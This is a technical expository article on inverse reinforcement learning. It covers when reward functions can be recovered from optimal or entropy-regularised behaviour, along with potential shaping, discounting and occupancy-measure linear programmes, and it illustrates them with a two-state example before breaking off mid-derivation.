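# Recovering reward functions from optimal behaviour, with and without discounting

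## The problem: from an optimal policy back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The goal is represented by a reward function, which gives a number for each thing the agent might do in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the task is to find the reward function. Control engineers study a closely related problem called inverse optimal control, and economists study a version called dynamic discrete choice, in which they estimate people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning branches and find in both that many different reward functions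 explain the same behaviour equally well, which makes it hard to recover the right one.

More data does not remove this ambiguity, because it remains even when the observer knows exactly how the environment works and has the agent's complete policy.

### Rewards, policies and horizons

All three fields can describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The horizon is the number of steps, possibly infinite, over which rewards count. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

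A world with two states shows most of what can go wrong. In state 1, the agent can stay or go to state 2. In state 2, it can only remain. A reward function for this world consists of three numbers: x for each step of staying in state 1, y for the step on which the agent goes to state 2, and z for each step in state 2. Suppose x = 1, y = 0 and z = 2. The agent can then give up a reward of 1 on one step to receive 2 instead of 1 on every later step.

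Whether it should go depends on how it adds up rewards. Suppose it maximises the discounted sum over an infinite horizon, with γ below 1. Staying forever earns x/(1 − γ), and going immediately earns y + γz/(1 − γ). With the numbers above, going is better whenever γ exceeds one half. At γ = 0.9, going earns 18 against 10 for staying, and at γ = 0.3 it earns 0.86 against 1.43.

Without discounting, the agent can instead maximise its total reward over a finite number of steps. With n steps left, going at once earns 2(n − 1) and staying throughout earns n. The agent goes if it has more than two steps left, is indifferent with exactly two, and stays on the last step, when it would have no time to collect the reward in state 2. Its policy therefore has to depend on time as well as state.

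The other undiscounted objective is the long-run average reward per step. Staying averages 1 and going averages 2. The reward y for the move doesn't affect the average, so the agent would go even if y were minus a million.

For the discounted objective, the standard tool is the value function V(s), the best expected sum of future rewards from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

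where the sum runs over next states s′. The quantity in square brackets is usually written Q(s,a): the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. At γ = 0.9 state 2 has value 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so Q(1, go) = 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying for one step and then going gives Q(1, stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. Going is better by 0.8. On a finite horizon the same equation holds with a separate V for each number of steps left, and γ may then equal 1. The long-run average needs a modified equation.

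### Turning the question round

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing the optimal control. Course slides from McGill University (2024) credit Kalman with solving the single-input case. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, when Thomas Sargent, for example, studied how firms' demand for labour changes over time.

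Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) brought the problem into machine learning. According to a summary on LessWrong, Russell's motives included the fact that humans and animals have no reward function an observer can read off, and apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a task from someone who can already do it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave the problem its usual form, for Markov decision processes. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the basic version as a question: given a known environment and an optimal policy, can we deduce the reward function that makes the policy optimal? On a finite horizon, as in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the given policy varies with time.

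In practice, an observer sees a sequence of states and actions and must first estimate the policy from it. Cao and colleagues treat this as a separate and easier task. If every state keeps recurring, the observer can count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the frequencies converge on the policy. But an optimal policy, in the usual sense, also chooses optimally in states the agent never visits, and the observer cannot see those choices. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy.

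### Two answers that always work

A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, because all policies then earn the same amount. As Amin and Singh point out, observing the agent in more environments cannot rule out a constant reward, which is consistent with everything a strictly optimal agent does in any of them.

A less trivial answer is a reward that pays 1 whenever the agent takes the action the observed policy chooses, and 0 otherwise. No step can pay more than 1, so the observed policy is optimal for every horizon and every discount factor. The bonus has to be the same in every state. Cao and colleagues allow any positive bonus in each state, which doesn't always work. Suppose the observed policy stays in state 1, and the reward pays 1 for staying, 0 for moving to state 2 and 100 for each step in state 2. At γ = 0.9, staying for ever earns 10 and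 leaving earns 900, so the observed policy is not optimal for this reward.

In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe the problem of "degeneracy", in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward from this set that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies, but this reward is not guaranteed to be the agent's own.

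### Why a copy of the policy is not enough

Keeping only the policy is reasonable for imitating an agent in an unchanged environment, but it may not predict behaviour once the environment changes. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules are their best responses to the conditions they face, so a change in government policy changes the rules too, and an economic model built from the old rules will forecast badly. Cao and colleagues apply this critique to inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that an observer may need agents' actual rewards, not just rewards that fit their observed behaviour, to predict what they will do in a changed environment.

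Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, at rates that have varied little. Past data therefore provide little evidence for predicting the effect of a tax cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute how the car market would settle at other rates.

The two-state world is a small example of this. At γ = 0.9 the agent goes to state 2. Suppose the door to state 2 jams, so that going leaves the agent in state 1. The real agent, which gets a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for going, now stays. A copy of its old policy keeps trying to go forever. An agent with the made-up bonus reward does too, because that reward gives 1 for going whether or not the door opens.

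That last case matters because the literature often recommends rewards over policies on the grounds that rewards transfer. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, says that a slight change in the environment will probably make a learned policy unusable but does not affect whether the reward function transfers. This is true of the agent's actual reward, but a reward that merely reproduces the old behaviour may transfer no better than the policy.

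### Two models of the agent

How much an observer can infer about the reward depends on how the observer assumes the agent chooses actions. The simplest model is the strictly optimal agent, which takes only actions with the highest Q. If such an agent chooses "go" in state 1, the observer learns that Q(1, go) is at least as large as Q(1, stay), but can't tell whether the gap is 0.8 or 800.

An entropy-regularised agent is more informative. It maximises expected reward plus λ times the randomness of its own choices, which the theory measures by the entropy of the policy in each state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). In the discounted case the best policy for this objective is

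π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q now includes the entropy bonuses still to come. Every action has positive probability, and better actions have more of it. As λ shrinks to zero the agent becomes strictly optimal, and as λ grows its choices become uniformly random. Taking logarithms turns the formula into something an observer can use:

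λ log [ π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent in the two-state world goes with probability 0.57 and stays with probability 0.43. An observer who knows λ can deduce from these probabilities that going is worth 0.30 more than staying. The gap was 0.8 for the strictly optimal agent. It is smaller here because staying keeps a choice open, and this agent values being able to randomise over choices. Knowing the gap helps the observer, but it gives only one equation in the three unknowns x, y and z.

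It is odd to attribute this taste for randomness to a person, and Rawat and Rust say they see no clear economic reason why anyone should care about the entropy of a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) partly defend the idea in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that someone who knows they make mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with tight connections, and that the entropy term roughly captures this caution. Economists derive the same formula without assuming a taste for randomness. Their agent is strictly optimal, but before each choice it receives a small random shock to the appeal of every action, which the observer cannot see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, this agent and the entropy-regularised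 agent with λ = 1 have identical policies, so an observer cannot distinguish them from any record of states and actions.

Other models of noisy choice can give different probabilities for the same rewards. The Boltzmann-rational agent, also common in the literature, applies the exponential formula to the ordinary Q, without future entropy bonuses, and here would go with probability 0.69. An observer who assumes the wrong model will therefore misinterpret how often the agent goes.

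With entropy regularisation, a constant reward no longer explains the observed behaviour, because it would make the agent choose uniformly at random. But another trivial solution exists. For λ = 1, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the logarithm of the observed policy as a reward. Here that reward is −0.55 for going, −0.86 for staying and 0 in state 2, and it reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. If the door is jammed, both actions lead back to state 1, so only the immediate rewards matter. The real agent would then stay 73 per cent of the time, but the logarithmic reward still predicts 43 per cent.

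### What counts as recovering a reward

Some ambiguity always remains, so anyone who claims to have recovered a reward needs to say what is left open. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this by saying that data determine a reward "up to" a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second.

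Behaviour alone cannot determine the exact reward function, because adding 5 to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount. At best, one can recover the reward up to an additive constant. This ambiguity matters little, since the constant doesn't affect behaviour in any other environment with the same horizon either.

The scale of the rewards also can't be recovered from the behaviour of a strictly optimal agent. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to the choice between dollars and cents, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Scale can be inferred from the behaviour of an entropy-regularised agent with a known λ. For example, doubling all the rewards would raise the probability of staying behind the jammed door from 73 to 88 per cent.

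Potential shaping is a more serious obstacle to recovering the reward. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over an infinite discounted future the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. In the two-state world, suppose Φ is 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. At γ = 0.9 the rewards (x, y, z) change from (1, 0, 2) to (1, 9, 1). The discounted total from state 1 is still 10 for staying there forever and 18 for going to state 2. But the original reward gives nothing for the move and more for staying in state 2 than in state 1, while the shaped reward gives 9 for the move and the same amount for staying in either state.

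Whether this matters in a new environment depends on how the reward is written, which is why the sources seem to disagree. Skalse and colleagues describe potential shaping as known to preserve optimal policies in every Markov decision process. They let the reward depend on the next state, so the shaping term changes when the next state does. If the door jams, a failed attempt to go would earn the original 0, and the agent would stay. Rawat and Rust show that shaped rewards give different predictions once the transition probabilities change, because the shaping term in r(s,a) keeps its old value. The agent would then keep pushing at the jammed door, earning 9 for each attempt.

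Letting the reward depend on the next state does not solve the observer's problem. While the door worked, no attempt to go ended in state 1, so the observed policy does not constrain the reward for that outcome.

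## Writing down every reward consistent with the policy

If the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the agent's whole policy, they can use the Bellman equation to derive a formula for all the reward functions that make the policy optimal. The formula contains quantities that the observer can choose freely, which are exactly those the policy does not determine.

### The strictly optimal agent

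Take a finite horizon with steps t = 0, 1, …, T − 1, and let the reward r_t(s,a) differ from step to step. After its last action the agent may also receive a terminal reward V_T(s), which depends on the state it ends in and is often zero. The value function and Q then need a time subscript too:

Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)]

where E averages over the next state s′. No action can be worth more than V_t(s). Call the difference A_t(s,a) = V_t(s) − Q_t(s,a) the shortfall of the action. It is zero for the best actions and positive for all others. Rearranging gives

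r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) − γE[V_{t+1}(s′)] − A_t(s,a)

A strictly optimal agent takes only the best actions, so A_t is zero on every action in the observed policy. On the other actions, A_t can be any non-negative number.

Every consistent reward therefore has this form. The converse also holds. Suppose we choose any numbers for V_0 to V_{T−1} and any non-negative shortfalls that are zero for the actions taken, and compute r_t from the formula. At the last step, Q_{T−1} equals V_{T−1} − A_{T−1}, and its maximum over actions is V_{T−1} because at least one action has no shortfall. So the chosen V_{T−1} is the value function at that step, and the observed actions attain it. The same argument then works for step T − 2, and so on back to the start. None of this requires γ < 1. On an infinite horizon, the time subscripts disappear and there is no last step to start from, but if γ < 1 the Bellman equation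 has only one bounded solution, so any bounded V we choose is the value function.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, state the formula for the undiscounted case and credit the result to Ng and Russell. They treat the formula as a map from a value function and a set of shortfalls to a reward, and they aim to learn the whole map. Learning a single consistent reward would be too easy, since a reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with the policy.

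*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives this formula with a plus sign before the next-value term, where there should be a minus. The proof starts from the correct equation for Q and subtracts the next value, but the sign flips in the final line. The error matters to anyone who uses the formula to generate rewards. Suppose the agent in the two-state world has two steps, no discounting and no terminal reward, and its policy is to go at the first step. Let the value at the second step be 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and set the first-step shortfalls to zero. With the minus sign, the first-step reward for staying in state 1 is 10 less than the reward for going, which cancels the 10 that the agent can collect at the second step by still being in state 1. With the plus sign, the reward for staying is 10 more than the reward for going,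 and staying also leads to the better state, so the observed policy is not optimal. The error bound that the paper derives next takes absolute values, so the wrong sign does not affect it.

The infinite-horizon version is easy to write out for the two-state world, where x is the reward for staying in state 1, y the reward for going and z the reward for each step in state 2. If the agent goes at γ = 0.9, the formula gives z = 0.1V(2), y = V(1) − 0.9V(2) and x = 0.1V(1) − A, with A at least zero. Eliminating the two values leaves a single condition:

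0.1y + 0.9z − x ≥ 0

We call the left-hand side the margin. For the rewards (1, 0, 2) it is 0.8, the same gap between going and staying that we computed earlier from the Bellman equation. An observer who sees this agent go learns that the margin is not negative, which rules out half of all possible reward functions.

### The entropy-regularised agent

For an agent with entropy weight λ, the exponential formula for the policy can be written as λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V now includes the entropy bonuses. Substituting r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] for Q gives

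r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The lower-case v indicates that the observer doesn't know the value function. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can't work it out from the policy, because for every function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that has v as its value function and π as its optimal policy.

If v is the value function, the formula gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). An entropy-regularised agent's value in a state is λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum over actions. Substituting this Q gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the Bellman equation for this agent.

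It remains to show that the true value function equals v everywhere. Suppose it exceeded v somewhere. At the state where the excess is largest, the excess comes entirely from excesses at later states, each multiplied by γ, so it is at most γ times itself. This is impossible for a positive number when γ is below 1. The same reasoning at the state with the largest deficit rules out a deficit.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument that makes the result less surprising. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are the values of v. In the two-state world there are three rewards and one informative probability, so two numbers remain undetermined.

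Suppose an observer sees that an agent with λ = 1 goes with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2. Write v1 and v2 for the values of the two states. Subtracting the formula for staying from the formula for going gives

r(go) − r(stay) = log(0.8/0.2) − γ(v2 − v1) = 1.386 − γ(v2 − v1)

If v2 − v1 = 2, the reward difference is −0.414 at γ = 0.9 and +0.386 at γ = 0.5. The two agents have the same policy, but the first gets less immediate reward from the move than from the alternative and makes it for what comes later, while the second gets more immediate reward from the move.

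| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying (x) | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| Reward for going (y) | −2.023 | −1.223 |
| Reward per step in state 2 (z) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Immediate preference, y − x | −0.414 | +0.386 |
| Probability of going | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The table sets v1 = 0 and v2 = 2. Even if we knew γ, we could not determine the sign of the immediate preference from the policy. At γ = 0.9, the sign changes when v2 − v1 passes 1.54, and the policy is consistent with differences above and below 1.54.

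Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ log π, the logarithmic reward from the two-state world with the jammed door. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it myopic because an agent with this reward can choose each action on its immediate reward alone. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, often makes this choice implicitly. These methods assume that the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions grows exponentially with its total reward. In the formula above, this amounts to setting λ to 1 and treating v as constant. The resulting reward is consistent with the policy, but the method selects it by assuming that the agent does not plan.

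On a finite horizon, the formula is the same with time subscripts, and v_T is the terminal reward. If the observer knows the terminal reward, the last step is better determined than the others. With a terminal reward of zero, the difference between the last-step rewards of two actions is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At earlier steps, an unknown continuation value again prevents the observer from recovering this difference, unless the observer can assume that the reward stays the same from step to step.

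### A cone and a flat subspace

The two formulas describe sets of very different shapes. For the strictly optimal agent with a deterministic policy on an infinite horizon, the observer can choose n values and n(k − 1) shortfalls. That gives nk free numbers, as many as the reward function has, so the consistent set has full dimension even though observing the agent rules out some rewards. The set is also a cone, because multiplying a consistent reward by a positive number, or adding two consistent rewards, gives another consistent reward. (On a finite horizon with a fixed nonzero terminal reward, it is a cone shifted away from the origin.)

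The exception is when a strictly optimal agent randomises between two actions. Both actions must then have zero shortfall, and each such tie removes a dimension from the set of consistent rewards. In the two-state world, a strictly optimal agent that sometimes goes and sometimes stays must have a margin of exactly zero.

For the entropy-regularised agent, the consistent set is flat and has n dimensions instead of nk. In a world with 100 states and 10 actions, a reward function has 1,000 numbers, and the policy leaves 100 degrees of freedom in choosing them. The set usually does not contain the origin, so the zero reward and rescaled versions of a consistent reward usually no longer fit the policy.

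In the two-state world the flat set is a plane. For π(go) = 0.8, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, eliminating v1 and v2 gives

0.1y + 0.9z − x = 1.587

The margin now has an exact value. The plane lies inside the half-space of rewards consistent with a strictly optimal agent, parallel to its boundary. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, choosing by the ordinary Q without future entropy bonuses, would get a parallel plane with a margin of 1.386. No reward lies on both planes, so an observer who assumes the wrong one of these two models gets an equally precise but incorrect answer.

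### What potential shaping covers

Both formulas contain the expression v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −v. Every consistent reward for an entropy-regularised agent is therefore a shaped version of λ log π, which the observer knows. For a strictly optimal agent, every consistent reward is a shaped version of −A, a penalty on the actions the agent avoids, and the observer doesn't know A.

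Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 for designers who already have a reward function and want to add hints that speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing. Shaping guarantees this in every environment. As Cao and colleagues note, this doesn't mean that shaping accounts for all the rewards consistent with one policy in one environment. In the two-state world, shaping never changes the margin, so the shaped rewards (1, 9, 1) have the same margin as the original (1, 0, 2), which is 0.8. The rewards (0, 0, 2) also make a strictly optimal agent go, but their margin is 1.8, so no shaping function can produce them from the original.

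For the entropy-regularised agent, two rewards that depend only on the current state and action give the same optimal policy exactly when they differ by shaping. Kang proves one direction by showing that adding v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to the reward raises Q by v(s) for every action in state s. This leaves the policy unchanged, because the exponential formula depends only on the differences in Q between actions. The converse follows from the theorem of Cao and colleagues, since two rewards with the same policy can differ only in their choice of v. Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, well before it appeared in machine learning.

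Skalse and colleagues work with rewards R(s,a,s′) that may also depend on the next state, and they find exactly which changes to the reward leave each kind of policy unchanged. For the entropy-regularised policy, these are potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for different outcomes of the same action while keeping their average the same. Exactly the same changes leave the Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged, even though its action probabilities differ from those of the entropy-regularised policy. If the reward depends only on s and a, there is nothing to redistribute, so only potential shaping remains.

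For strictly optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues define an "optimality-preserving transformation", which is the cone in different notation. It requires a function Ψ of the state such that the expected reward plus γΨ(s′) never exceeds Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the optimal actions. Ψ corresponds to V, and the shortfall in the inequality is A. Their version is slightly stricter than the cone above because they assume that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability, so an action the agent never takes must have a shortfall strictly above zero. This excludes the boundary of the cone, including the constant rewards, unless the agent uses every action in every state. Whether a constant reward can explain a policy that leaves some actions unused therefore depends on whether the observer may assume that an indifferent agent would take every action.

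These results assume that the observer knows the whole policy. If the observer has only the agent's trajectories, the rewards in unreachable parts of the environment can also take any value. A strictly optimal agent leaves more of the reward undetermined, because it may avoid states it could easily reach. For example, if the agent stays in state 1 forever, the reward z in state 2 can be arbitrarily large, as long as y is low enough that entering state 2 is no better than staying. With x = 1 and z = 100, this holds for any y ≤ −890.

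### When the leftover ambiguity matters

An observer rarely needs the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues propose testing whether the remaining ambiguity does any harm by checking whether any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same answer in the intended use. If they always do, the observer can safely use any reward consistent with the data. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee the right answer from these data, however much of them it has.

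In the two-state world, data from the entropy-regularised agent determine only the margin, so they are good enough for any use that depends only on the margin. One such use is finding the strictly optimal policy at γ = 0.9, which depends on the margin's sign. Another is comparing the values of policies. Going at once earns y + 9z and staying forever earns 10x, so the difference is ten times the margin, or 15.87 for every reward on the plane. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves in general that shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same for all consistent rewards. An observer could compute this difference from log π without knowing the true reward. The result holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the agent acted.

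The question of whether the agent likes the move itself fails the test because the answer depends on y − x, which varies over the plane. The question of what the agent will do when the door jams fails for the same reason. The agent would keep pushing at the jammed door 40 per cent of the time if v2 − v1 = 2, but 62 per cent of the time if v2 − v1 = 1, and both values fit the original policy equally well.

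The test can also be used to rank data. A strictly optimal policy shows only that the margin is not negative. This is enough to recompute the same policy, but not to predict how often an entropy-regularised agent with the same reward would go. The entropy-regularised policy, however, does determine the strictly optimal one. Any method that works from an estimate of Q inherits Q's ambiguity. Rewards that differ only by redistribution between outcomes have the same Q, so no later step can tell them apart.

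Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any expected reward at all in a new environment if the action's transition probabilities differ from those in the old one. Suppose trying the door succeeds half the time, and the true reward is 2 whether it opens or not. A reward of 492 for success and −488 for failure has the same average, so it leads to the same policy. If someone then oils the hinges and the door opens 60 per cent of the time, the expected reward of trying it rises to 100 under this reward function but stays at 2 under the true one.

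Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. Someone with good reason to think that the agent cares only about the current state and action can rule out the 492 and the −488. This does not rule out shaping, though, and the two predictions for the jammed door relied only on shaping.

### Continuous states and actions

The counting argument needs finitely many states and actions, but the formula does not. When a driver chooses a steering angle from a continuous range, for example, any exact angle has probability zero, so the observer has to replace π with a probability density. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for very general state and action spaces. Their agent is entropy-regularised and acts over a finite horizon without discounting, and its rewards are bounded and may change over time. They show that two rewards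 give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and arbitrary changes on states and actions that the agent encounters with probability zero.

The second kind of change is the continuous version of changing the reward in unreachable states. An entropy-regularised agent with a bounded reward spreads its choices over all the available actions, so every such agent has the same zero-probability events. These events depend only on the environment and the starting distribution, not on the unknown reward. If the observer knows the density everywhere, including in places the agent never reaches, the only change left is shaping. With continuous states, the observer can choose a whole function v instead of a list of n numbers.

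### Discounting when rewards can change over time

Several of the finite-horizon results above leave out discounting. For a strictly optimal agent this costs nothing, as long as the reward may vary with time. The discounted objective on a finite horizon is the expected value of

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^{T−1}r_{T−1} + γᵀV_T

which is also the undiscounted total of the rewards γᵗr_t, with terminal reward γᵀV_T. The two problems rank all policies identically. Multiplying the formula for the consistent set by γᵗ shows the same thing: the values and shortfalls shrink by γᵗ, and what remains is the formula with γ = 1. So for any γ above zero, discounting only rescales the consistent set, one step at a time.

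In the two-state world with rewards (1, 0, 2), three steps and γ = 0.5, staying throughout earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 and going at once earns 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent stays. An undiscounted agent with the same rewards would get 3 for staying and 4 for going at once, so it would go. If the undiscounted agent's rewards instead halve at every step, from (1, 0, 2) to (0.5, 0, 1) to (0.25, 0, 0.5), its totals are 1.75 and 1.5, the same as the discounting agent's, and it also stays. Observing the policy therefore cannot distinguish an agent that discounts the future from one whose rewards shrink over time.

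Cao and colleagues discount the entropy-regularised agent's entropy bonus as well as its reward, so the equivalent undiscounted agent has an entropy weight of γᵗλ at step t. This shrinking weight would make the agent more decisive if its rewards stayed fixed, but they shrink at the same rate, so its action probabilities are unchanged. An observer who assumes a constant λ and no discounting can still explain the policy, because the formula gives a consistent reward for any choice of γ and λ. Those rewards will differ from the original ones multiplied by γᵗ.

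## Checking a reward with discount-weighted occupancy measures

The formula for the consistent set generates rewards from value functions that the observer chooses freely. But the observer often starts with a candidate reward, such as a guess about what a driver wants, and needs to know whether it fits the behaviour. The observer can check this more quickly than by solving the decision problem for each candidate and comparing policies, because the agent's return depends on its policy only through how often the agent visits each state and action.

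### Counting discounted visits

Suppose the agent's first state comes from a start distribution μ0. The occupancy measure d(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit at time t counts γᵗ:

d(s,a) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in s and takes a at time t, and 0 otherwise. We write d(s) for the sum over actions. The measure sums to 1/(1 − γ) over all states and actions, and some papers multiply it by 1 − γ to turn it into a probability distribution.

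In the two-state world, an agent that starts in state 1 has these occupancies:

| Discount factor | Policy | Staying in state 1 | Going | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stay forever | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Go at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Stay forever | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Go at once | 0 | 1 | 9 |

An agent is in state s′ either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere one step earlier, and each step of delay costs a factor of γ. The occupancies therefore satisfy a flow equation:

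d(s′) = μ0(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

where the sum runs over all s and a. For the agent that goes at γ = 0.9, the equation for state 2 reads 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9).

Conversely, every non-negative d that satisfies the flow equation is the occupancy measure of some policy, as Liu and Li (2026) note in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Dividing by each state's total occupancy recovers the policy, π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s). For example, an agent that flips a fair coin in state 1 to decide whether to stay or go has, at γ = 0.9, occupancies of 0.91 for staying, 0.91 for going and 8.18 for state 2. The total for state 1 is 1.82, so each action has probability 0.91/1.82 = 1/2. If d(s) = 0, the formula gives 0/0, so the occupancies don't determine what the policy would do in that state.

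### Comparing returns

The expected return of a policy is Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), the reward for each state-action pair times its expected discounted number of visits, summed over all pairs. For a fixed environment and discount factor, the possible occupancy measures d form a polytope, a flat-sided shape defined by the flow equation and the condition d ≥ 0. The return is linear in d. If the start distribution gives every state positive probability, a reward is consistent with a policy exactly when the policy's d maximises the return over this polytope. If some states have zero starting probability, this checks only whether the policy is optimal from the start distribution.

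For the two-state world the polytope is a line segment, with "stay forever" at one end and "go at once" at the other. The coin-flipping agent lies on it, one eleventh of the way from going to staying. A linear function on a segment reaches its maximum at an end, so it is enough to compare the two ends. With x for the reward for staying, y for going and z for each step in state 2, the table gives the conditions for going to be optimal:

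- at γ = 0.5, y + z ≥ 2x
- at γ = 0.9, y + 9z ≥ 10x (the earlier condition that the margin is not negative)

Suppose the reward is 0 for staying, −3 for going and 1 for each step in state 2. At γ = 0.5, going earns −3 + 1 = −2 and staying earns 0, so the reward fails. At γ = 0.9, going earns −3 + 9 = 6 and the reward passes. The result changes at γ = 0.75. Whether a reward fits an observed policy therefore depends on the discount factor.

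This comparison is for strictly optimal agents. For an entropy-regularised agent, the entropy term pulls the occupancies away from the corners of the polytope.

Comparing corners is infeasible in larger problems. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, and with 100 states and 10 actions there can be as many as 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

### The value function as a certificate

Finding the best d is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear programme has a dual, with one variable for each of the original constraints. Here the flow equation supplies one constraint per state, so the dual has one variable V(s) per state. It minimises Σ μ0(s)V(s) subject to

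V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] for every state and action.

The value function solves it. We call the left side minus the right side the slack. When V is the value function, the slack equals the shortfall A(s,a) from the formula for the consistent set.

To see how the two programmes fit together, multiply the flow equation by V(s′), add up over the states and subtract the return:

Σ μ0(s)V(s) − Σ r(s,a)d(s,a) = Σ d(s,a) [V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − r(s,a)]

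The right-hand side is the slack weighted by occupancy. No term in it is negative, so no policy can earn more than Σ μ0(s)V(s). A policy reaches this bound exactly when the slack is zero at every state and action it visits, a condition called complementary slackness. To test a reward, the observer can therefore look for a V whose slack is never negative and is zero at every state and action the agent visits. Such a V proves that the behaviour is optimal from the start distribution, without examining any other policy. If no such V exists, the behaviour is not optimal for that reward. The smallest gap between the bound and the agent's return, over all V with non-negative slack, is then the amount by which the agent falls short of the optimal return.

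For the reward (0, −3, 1) at γ = 0.9, the best values are V(1) = 6 and V(2) = 10. Staying has a slack of 0.6, and the other actions have none. The observed agent never stays, so the reward passes. At γ = 0.5, the best values are V(1) = 0 and V(2) = 2, and going has a slack of 2. The agent goes once, so the gap is 2, which is the amount it loses by not staying.

All these conditions are linear in r as well as in V. An observer can therefore treat the reward as unknown too and use a solver to search the consistent set directly, adding any other linear restrictions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write the set this way in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, then extend it to agents that make mistakes.

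### Shaping at the right discount factor and at the wrong one

Occupancies also show what happens when someone shapes a reward with a discount factor other than the agent's. At the agent's own γ, potential shaping changes the return of a policy by

γ Σ d(s,a)P(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Σ d(s)Φ(s)

The first term equals Σ (d(s) − μ0(s))Φ(s) by the flow equation. The parts with d(s) cancel, leaving −Σ μ0(s)Φ(s). This is the negative of the start state's expected potential, which is the same for every policy.

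Now suppose that someone shapes the reward with a discount factor γ′, but the agent discounts at γ. The first term is then γ′/γ times as large, and the change in return becomes

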